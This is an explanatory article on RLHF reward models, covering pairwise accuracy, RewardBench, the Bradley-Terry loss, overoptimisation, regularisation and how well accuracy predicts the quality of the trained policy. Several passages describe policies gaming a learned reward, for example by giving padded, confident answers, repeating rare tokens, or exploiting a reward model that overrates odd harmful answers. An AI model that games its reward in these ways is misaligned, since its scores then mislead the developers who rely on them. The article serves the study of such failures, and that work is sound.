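# Reward model accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it

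## What does a reward model do, and what is pairwise accuracy?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a faithful summary, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. The reward model learns from a limited number of these comparisons how to score any answer. Developers then train the language model, called the "policy" in this setting, to produce answers that score highly.

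The recipe took its present form at OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to instructions in general, producing the InstructGPT models. Automatic checks have since replaced learned reward models for some tasks, such as math, where a program can compare an answer with a key, and code, where it can run tests. Learned reward models remain in use where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, includes a stage for open-ended quality in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the policy's answers to prompts from a pool of 75,815.

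### From a preference pair to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer that a person preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

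The network itself is usually a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, removed and a layer with a single output in its place. To fit that output to the labels, developers assume a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is exp(r), with r the reward model's score, then for a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b:

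P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

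If the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague answer 0.5, the gap is 1, the implied probability that a person prefers the Rayleigh answer is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. If the Rayleigh answer scores 3 points higher than the vague one, the loss is only 0.05.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and OpenAI had to set one by shifting them so that the answers written by its labellers averaged 0. The loss on any single pair keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart after their order is right, though with less and less force.

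### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

The usual test of a reward model asks less of it than the loss does. Take N labelled pairs that played no part in training, score both answers in each, and count how often the preferred answer comes out ahead:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(xᵢ, aᵢ) > r(xᵢ, bᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, uses 1,024 test pairs and divides the number of correct pairs by 1,024. The sky pair counts as correct with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and it would count equally with scores of 0.51 and 0.50.

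Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the practical ceiling is often well below 100% because people disagree. The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a separate group of labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Accuracy also improves slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. A change to the training method that lowers accuracy by two points therefore looks like a large loss.

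Until 2024, most developers reported accuracy on held-out portions of their own preference data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a common benchmark and a public leaderboard. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher. For many of the pairs, people can verify the reason for the preference, such as a bug in the rejected code or a wrong fact, which avoids some of the noise in ordinary preference labels. The main sections cover chat (358 items), harder chat with trick questions (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431), and a fifth section of older test sets counts at half weight. Of more than 80 models in the first round, the best had an overall score of 89.0, with 96.9 on chat and 76.8 on the harder chat items.

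*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes accuracy on a fixed test set as the typical way to assess reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still calls the original RewardBench the most widely used benchmark. The new benchmark keeps accuracy as its main measure but makes the task harder by requiring the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%.

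### What the scores are for

Developers use a reward model to get better answers out of a policy, so a high place on a leaderboard is useful only if it helps them do that. They have two main ways of using the model.

One is to train the policy by a policy-gradient method, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. Then the cycle starts again with the changed policy. The quantity to maximise is

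J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, y an answer drawn from it, π₀ the policy at the start of training, and E the average over prompts and answers. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's distribution over answers has moved from π₀'s, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

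The alternative, best-of-n, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the distance grows slowly with n.

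Both uses turn the score into a target, and a score that was a decent guide to quality may then stop being one. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

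Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues made it cheap to study by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose judgements are treated as the truth. The gold model labels the comparisons, smaller reward models are trained on those labels, and the experimenter can measure the gold score at every step of optimisation against a smaller model. The gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy may safely move for a given number of comparisons.

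Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model, even on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect what people want. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score.

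### Regularising the reward model

One response is to change how the reward model learns. To regularise it is to add something to its training that discourages certain ways of fitting the labels. The general form is

total loss = preference loss + λ × penalty

The preference loss is usually the Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty grows with whatever the developer wants less of, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), an early example, adds a language-modelling loss, so the network must still predict the preferred answer's text as well as score that answer above the other. Some methods use a hard constraint or extra training pairs instead of a penalty, for the same purpose.

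The KL term in J(π) is also a regulariser, and Lambert treats it as one in *Lecture 10*, but it acts on the policy. It limits how much the policy can change to score higher under a given reward model. A penalty on the reward model changes the scores themselves, and a developer can use both at once.

In most of machine learning, a penalty is justified by better results on held-out data. It cannot bring the preference loss on the training pairs below its unpenalised minimum, but it may stop the network from memorising noise and so raise accuracy on new pairs. With reward models, a penalty can also lower that accuracy. If labellers somewhat favour long answers in both the training and test pairs, a reward model that relies on length will get some test pairs right for that reason alone, and penalising its use of length will make it get those pairs wrong. The regularised model will then score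 lower on RewardBench or any similar test.

### How accuracy and usefulness can part

A less accurate reward model may or may not produce a worse policy, depending on where it makes mistakes. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since a reward model learns to classify preferences, but developers use it to train a good policy.

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs in which each mistake counts the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are, and the spread of scores affects how fast a policy learns. They add that benchmark pairs are mostly off-policy, meaning that the answers come from sources other than the policy in training. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own (on-policy) answers, and its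 accuracy on those may be quite different.

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, so a single large scoring error can decide the outcome. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could score them far too high while hardly increasing its measured error.

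An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad and written in an odd style, while the other 99% are ordinary answers of varying quality. Reward model A ranks every pair of ordinary answers correctly but scores the odd answers above all the others. Reward model B correctly scores the odd answers below all the others but misranks one in ten pairs of ordinary answers, always pairs of nearly equal quality. About 2% of random pairs contain one odd answer and one ordinary one, so A's accuracy is about 98% and B's is about 90%.

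Under best-of-n, A selects a bad answer whenever at least one of the n candidates is odd. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% of prompts at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. B selects an odd answer only if all n candidates are odd, and its other mistakes do little harm because they misorder answers of similar quality. A benchmark with answers from other models might contain no odd answers, and A would then score 100%.

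Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions of training data under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. Similar problems persist when training includes a penalty on the policy, such as the KL term. This worst-case result shows that such reward models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

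Policy-gradient training may be less exposed to reward model errors than best-of-n with a large n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simplified policy, that an answer's influence on the training update is proportional to its current probability. Wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers therefore make almost no difference over a limited stretch of training, but the longer the training, the more improbable those answers have to be. Some rewards can also remain reliable after the policy starts to change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs of 25,600 samples each, on questions with an answer key, in which the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. Open-ended answers have no key, so a developer choosing between A and B for such answers would normally have only the accuracy figures to go by. Can a regularised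 reward model that ranks fewer pairs correctly train a better policy?

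## How is a loss of accuracy weighed against a gain in the policy?

Weighing the two requires a controlled experiment. A developer trains two reward models from the same base network on the same preference pairs, one with λ at 0 and one with the regulariser on. Both score the same held-out pairs, and the difference in their accuracy is the loss. The developer then trains two copies of one starting policy, one against each reward model, with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. A judge that wasn't used to train either reward model compares the two policies' answers to new prompts. The result is a trade-off if the regularised model ranks fewer pairs correctly, its policy wins more often, and both differences are too large to be due to chance.

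Few published comparisons of reward models change only one thing. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine existing reward models to score the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model to prefer the top-scoring answer to a lower-ranked one. The pipelines were otherwise identical, but the reward models differed in size, base network and training data, so a better policy can't be traced to a single cause. By contrast, the ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* differ only in the share of training labels that the experimenters flipped at random.

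Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, equalised the accuracy of two reward models. The one built on Qwen reached 86.6% with 20,000 training pairs, against 79.7% for the one built on Llama, so they cut the Qwen model's data to 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to 79.5%. If policies trained on the matched models still differ by more than chance, the cause is something that accuracy does not measure.

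### Choosing the judge

The cheapest independent judge is a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Since every label comes from the gold model, the experimenter also knows the right order of every test pair.

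A gold model is still a reward model, though. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do the task. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If the gold model and both trained models score confident padding too highly, a policy can learn to pad without lowering its gold score.

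Clean labels can distort the comparison too, because a regulariser meant to stop a reward model from fitting noisy or biased labels has little to correct when one consistent model supplied them all. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version in which they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which adds noise but not bias.

Some recent designs guard against these problems. Wang and colleagues average two gold models built on different base networks. The two models agreed on 91.4% of 444 calibration pairs. Because both come from the same families as the reward models under test, the team also checked them against two judges from an unrelated family. Those judges agreed with the average on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran their tests once with a gold model and again on real preference data,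 where language models or people replace the gold model.

A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which a language-model judge picks its answer over another answer. Win rates can behave much like gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward for policies trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These win rates followed the same form of curve against KL divergence that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores.

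Random mistakes by a judge only shrink the measured difference. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 14% of prompts, independently of which policy wrote which answer, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 0.5 + (1 − 2 × 0.14) × 0.05, or 53.6%. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can reverse the result. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one formatted with headings and lists. The order of the answers, a well-known problem with earlier judges, had very little effect, but four of the judges favoured the formatted answer by 40 to 76 percentage points. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on a subsample of 30 pairs. A regulariser that discourages decorative formatting would therefore look worse under most of these judges than it would to people.

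Length can mislead a judge as well. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, has a GPT-4 judge compare each model with a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers moved between 22.9% and 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

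P(win) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + prompt term)

ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Setting ΔL to 0 and averaging over prompts estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. The range for the baseline model narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

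Length control may remove part of a real gain when a policy's answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needed. It also doesn't correct for formatting. If one of the two reward models discourages length, the raw win rate probably understates its policy's quality and the length-controlled rate may overstate it, so an experimenter should report both.

Human judges avoid the errors peculiar to models, but they are expensive. Frick and colleagues put their nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes, which gave each policy's rating a 95% interval of about ±10 points. On the site's Elo scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. The best of the nine policies led the worst by 44 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 56.3%. Voters may also share the tastes of the labellers who supplied the training data, including a preference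 for length, so Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings adjusted for style.

### Giving both policies the same chance

Two reward models can use different scales, which makes it harder to give them the same budget. Suppose the regularised model's scores are half as spread out as the other's. With the same β in E[r] − β × KL, the KL penalty is then twice as large relative to the reward. The policy will move less from its starting point and may overoptimise less, and an experimenter could attribute to the regulariser an effect that a larger β would have produced without it. Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained with no KL penalty, expected the scale to make almost no difference in their runs.

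The usual remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed on a common set of answers. For this set, Wang and colleagues use answers from all their starting policies to held-out prompts. But some regularisers work by shrinking the scores, and standardising partly undoes their effect. In that case, tuning β separately for each reward model is a fairer test.

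Comparing policies across experiments that use different gold models also requires a common scale. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* divides the gain in gold reward from training on the reward model by the gain from training directly on the gold model. If the starting policy scores 0, training on the reward model reaches 1.2 and training on the gold model reaches 2.0, the ratio is 0.6.

The result also depends on which checkpoint is evaluated. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which the reward came from a written rubric. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. In such a run, a regulariser that only delays the decline appears very effective at step 600 but shows no benefit at the peak. *Rubric Dropout* reports the peak and the average over steps 400 to 600 separately. Bukharin and colleagues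 measure how long training can continue before quality falls.

Comparing best checkpoints assumes that the developer can identify the best one, which requires a reliable judge during training. It also favours noisy runs, because the peak of a noisy curve is partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues smooth the curve before locating its peak.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence shows whether one reward model gives more quality for the same amount of movement away from the initial policy. It also reveals when a regulariser only slows that movement, because the policy then reaches the same quality at the same distance, but later in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* defines the ideal comparison this way but uses equal hyperparameters instead, because KL divergence is hard to control during training. Equal KL divergence is also unsuitable for comparing different optimisation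 methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, and that a policy can move in directions that affect neither the training reward nor the gold reward.

A fair comparison also requires equal amounts of training data. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons. A method that regularises by adding training pairs therefore needs a control that adds the same number of ordinary pairs instead.

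Finally, testing one value of λ shows only one trade-off between accuracy and policy quality. Sweeping λ upwards from 0 shows whether policy quality rises before it falls, and how much accuracy has been lost at its peak. Researchers should tune the unregularised model's learning rate and number of passes over the data as carefully as they tune λ. Otherwise the regularised model may do better because they tried more versions of it.

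### How much of the difference is chance

A test set is a sample of the pairs that it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share p measured on n independent items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a reward model ranks 80% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,985) = 0.0073, or about 0.7 points, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±1.4 points. For a win rate of 50% on 3,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so any result between 48.2% and 51.8% is compatible with two equally good policies. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points. Single sections of a benchmark can have even larger standard errors, such as 2.1 points at 70% accuracy on RewardBench's 456 harder chat items.

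Now suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Treating the two figures as separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 1.05 points, and a fall of 2 points just misses the usual threshold. But both models scored the same pairs, and pairs that both rank correctly or both rank wrongly contribute nothing to the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If the unregularised model alone is right on a share b of the pairs and the regularised model alone on a share c, then

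SE of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

With b = 5% and c = 3%, the standard error is 0.52 points, so the same fall is now almost four standard errors. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some items being easy for both models and others hard for both.

A direct contest between two policies is paired, since both answer each prompt. When each policy is compared with a common opponent, the experimenter should take the difference between their scores on each prompt. Averaging over several sampled answers per prompt reduces the noise further, because a policy may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates these effects for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. To detect a difference between two typical models, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 points, a paired test needs 8, and a paired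 test that averages over repeated answers needs 2 to 4.

These formulas assume independent items. A test set with ten rewordings of each pair has far fewer independent items than rows, and Miller found that allowing for such clusters can triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would raise the 0.9 points above to between 1.5 and 2.3.

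More prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. An error bar over prompts describes two particular policies, but the question is about the regulariser, and a new random seed gives a different reward model and a different policy. Suppose a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2.8 points from seed variation alone, which falls to 1.3 with five runs on each side. Wang, Du and colleagues ran policy training three times for each combination of policy and reward model, but used one seed of each reward model, so their repeats measure variation from policy training but not from reward-model training.

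Sweeping λ also makes it more likely that some setting will look better by chance. If five settings have no effect and each win rate has an independent error of 0.9 points, the best of the five will look about one point better than the baseline on average. Choosing λ on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another removes this bias.

### Three reasons why accuracy can fall

Once a fall in accuracy is clearly real, its cause matters more than its size. The regularised model may have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. This is a real loss, but how much harm it does depends on which answers the model now confuses.

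The model may instead have lost accuracy because it stopped fitting quirks of the benchmark. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in every maths pair in RewardBench the correct solution puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model that ignores such formats loses the accuracy they provide, but that loss doesn't make it less useful for training a policy.

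Accuracy may also fall because the reward model no longer matches biased labels, such as those from labellers who favour long answers. In that case, the shorter answer was just as good or better in some of the pairs that the benchmark now counts as mistakes.

Extra test sets can separate the three. One kind has new prompts with the usual sort of labels. Another has the original pairs with the wording or format changed, as in *reWordBench*, which applies 28 such transformations to RewardBench. A third has answers that a program can check. For example, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from a single model on established tests of maths, code, science and instruction-following, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. A baseline that judges by verbosity alone got 46% of these pairs right, slightly worse than guessing. The table gives the expected result for the regularised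 model relative to the unregularised one.

| Why accuracy fell | Fresh pairs, usual labels | Original pairs, format or wording changed | Pairs with checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates less well | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Lost its fit to benchmark quirks | About equal | Higher | About equal |
| Disagrees with biased labels | Lower | Lower | Equal or higher |

The last row differs from the middle one because a long answer usually remains the longer of the two after rewording, so the labellers' bias still has an effect. In practice, the causes can occur together. Wu and colleagues tested a regularised model that scored 3.1 points below the standard one on RewardBench's original chat pairs and 4.3 points above it on the altered versions, which suggests that lost quirks were the main cause.

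A benchmark with fresh pairs may also be harder than the old one. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, than on the original, but Malik and colleagues also changed the task to picking the one right answer among four. Comparing how far the two models drop is therefore more useful than looking at the size of either drop alone.

A more serious limit of checked answers is that they exist for maths and code, where developers have less need of a learned reward model. For open-ended answers, the nearest substitute is a test set in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which the better answer is concise and the worse one is wordy, and reward models that do well on these pairs tend to produce policies with less length bias. Such a set can show that a reward model no longer relies on length, but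 someone still has to decide which answer is better.

### Why the two measures have no exchange rate

Accuracy and win rate measure different things, so if a regulariser lowers accuracy by two points and raises the policy's win rate by five, the two changes can't be compared directly. Accuracy is measured for a reward model on a fixed set of pairs, while a win rate also depends on the opponent, the judge and how hard the policy was optimised. In the invented example of reward models A and B, A's lead in accuracy stayed the same as n grew, but its share of bad selections increased.

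The size of a gain in win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose that the new policy beats the old one 55% of the time, and that the old one beats a much stronger model 10% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the improvement multiplies the odds of winning by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which raises the win rate against the stronger model from 10% to only 12%. The same improvement is therefore a gain of two percentage points against the stronger model, compared with five against the old policy, where an even match would be 50%.

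A sound comparison of policies already includes the harm from the reward model's mistakes, because the policy learned from all of its scores, including the wrong ones. A developer should therefore not subtract the loss of accuracy from the gain in the policy. The loss counts separately only if the developer also uses the reward model for another job, such as filtering training data or ranking answers from other models.

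## How well does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies that compare many reward models. Researchers measure each model's accuracy, use the model to train a policy or select answers, and calculate how closely accuracy tracks the quality of the resulting policy or answers. If accuracy predicted quality almost perfectly, a developer would not need to train a policy before rejecting any regulariser that lowers accuracy.

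The usual measure of agreement between accuracy and policy quality is Pearson's correlation, r. It is 1 if quality rises in a straight line with accuracy, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and −1 if quality falls in a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's τ compares reward models in pairs. If there are no ties, the more accurate model gives the better policy in a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs.

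### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a synthetic experiment with ten reward models, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it, which gives 90 combinations. Accuracy is how often a stand-in agrees with the gold model on the answer pairs in RewardBench. For best-of-n, each stand-in chose among 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO with no KL penalty.

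The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ was 0.66 and 0.47, so the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The figures are also uncertain because all 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. In a later table for the same reward models, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a KL penalty is 0.48 instead of 0.61.

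The choice of test pairs also changed the correlation. Accuracy on on-policy answers, here taken from the starting model, correlated slightly more strongly with PPO results than accuracy on RewardBench's original answers did (0.65 against 0.61), but less strongly with best-of-n results (0.64 against 0.75).

How well accuracy predicted policy quality depended more on the quality of the answers in each test pair than on their source. The team ranked sampled answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middling answer, while best-of-n results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer. The paper's explanation is that PPO optimises more aggressively and so produces more high-quality answers, which makes the reward model's mistakes among good answers more harmful.

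Testing the reward model on the same subject as the task improved predictions only for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. With PPO, the correlation for maths was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67.

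The team also tested calibration error, which measures how far the probabilities implied by the score gaps are from the observed frequencies. It had almost no relationship with the quality of the policy (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). Better calibration is therefore not enough reason to use a regulariser that narrows the gaps between scores.

Flipping labels at random is only one way to make a reward model worse. It adds errors of no particular kind, whereas a regulariser is meant to change which errors the model makes. All ten reward models had the same small penalty on squared scores, so the experiment did not test the effect of varying that penalty.

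### Selecting on a noisy score

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also examines how much harm a given loss of accuracy should do in theory. It starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the simplest version, regressional Goodhart, random error is enough to cause this. Selecting for a high score selects for error as well as quality, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by having an error in its favour. Excellent answers are rare, so many of the top scorers are fairly good answers with a favourable error.

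Suppose that the score is r = q + z, where q is the answer's true quality relative to the average and z is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations s and σ, the average quality of answers with score c is

E[q | r = c] = c × s² / (s² + σ²)

If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points better than the mean, and the other 1.5 points are error.

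Accuracy depends on the same two quantities. Let ρ = s / √(s² + σ²), which is the correlation between score and quality. For randomly chosen pairs of answers,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The paper writes this as an equivalent integral and solves it numerically. At 75% accuracy, ρ² = 0.5, so half of any above-average score is error. At 90% accuracy, about a tenth is error.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much improvement is lost when accuracy falls. Under these assumptions, best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement that selecting on true quality would achieve, whatever the value of n. That fraction is 0.81 at 80% accuracy and 0.77 at 78%. A regulariser whose only effect was to add random error, lowering accuracy from 80% to 78%, would therefore reduce the improvement by about 5%.

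In this model, stronger selection always raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. So random error of this kind can't explain why true quality falls in the later stage of overoptimisation. For true quality to fall, the errors must be especially large among the highest-scoring answers, as in the invented example where reward model A overrates a few odd ones.

In the experiments, accuracy alone was not enough to tell whether a proxy reward model's errors would only slow improvement or eventually reverse it. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. When the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, although some were about as accurate as those in the first case.

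### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, a family of older, much smaller language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained policies with PPO against reward models of different accuracy and found that, for every task and every size of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

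The reward models differed in accuracy because they had trained for different lengths of time. The relevance models trained for 2 to 2,852 steps and had accuracies of 49% to 69%. The factuality models trained for 2 to 1,256 steps and had accuracies of 64% to 77%, and the completeness models trained for 30 to 5,730 steps and had accuracies of 44% to 70%. Accuracy is therefore confounded with training length, and something else that changes during training, such as how extreme a reward model's scores are, could have produced the result. Separating the two would require models with the same accuracy but different training lengths, or with the same training length but different accuracies.

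Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. But overfitting normally lowers accuracy on held-out data, and these models had the highest accuracy on the test sets. Overfitting could still be the explanation if it lowered accuracy only on answers unlike those in the test sets, such as the policy's own later answers, but they did not measure accuracy on those.

The only judges were three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These are less than one point above the accuracies of the best reward models tested. If a judge shares mistakes with any of the tested models, it probably shares them with the most thoroughly trained ones, which would favour the accurate models. The judges' weakness therefore doesn't explain the paradox, but it does make small differences between policies hard to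 trust.

A more serious problem is that the result could be due to chance. The published settings list a single random seed, and the results are the peaks of surfaces plotted over reward model accuracy and training steps. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten, so the peak would usually fall at another model even without a paradox. The finding recurs across three tasks and three sizes of T5, which supports it, but without error bars it is hard to say how strongly.

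The rewards don't suggest a common cause either. Compared with the most accurate reward model for each quality, the one that led to the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. Stopping training early is a form of regularisation, so the result is relevant to whether regularisation can help, but it doesn't show that lower accuracy made the policies better.

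### Human votes, hard pairs and standard tests

Frick and colleagues designed their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict how people would rate a trained policy. It includes 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena users. Across their nine reward models, accuracy on these pairs correlated at 0.77 with the policies' Arena ratings. None of the other measures they tried on the same votes did better. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

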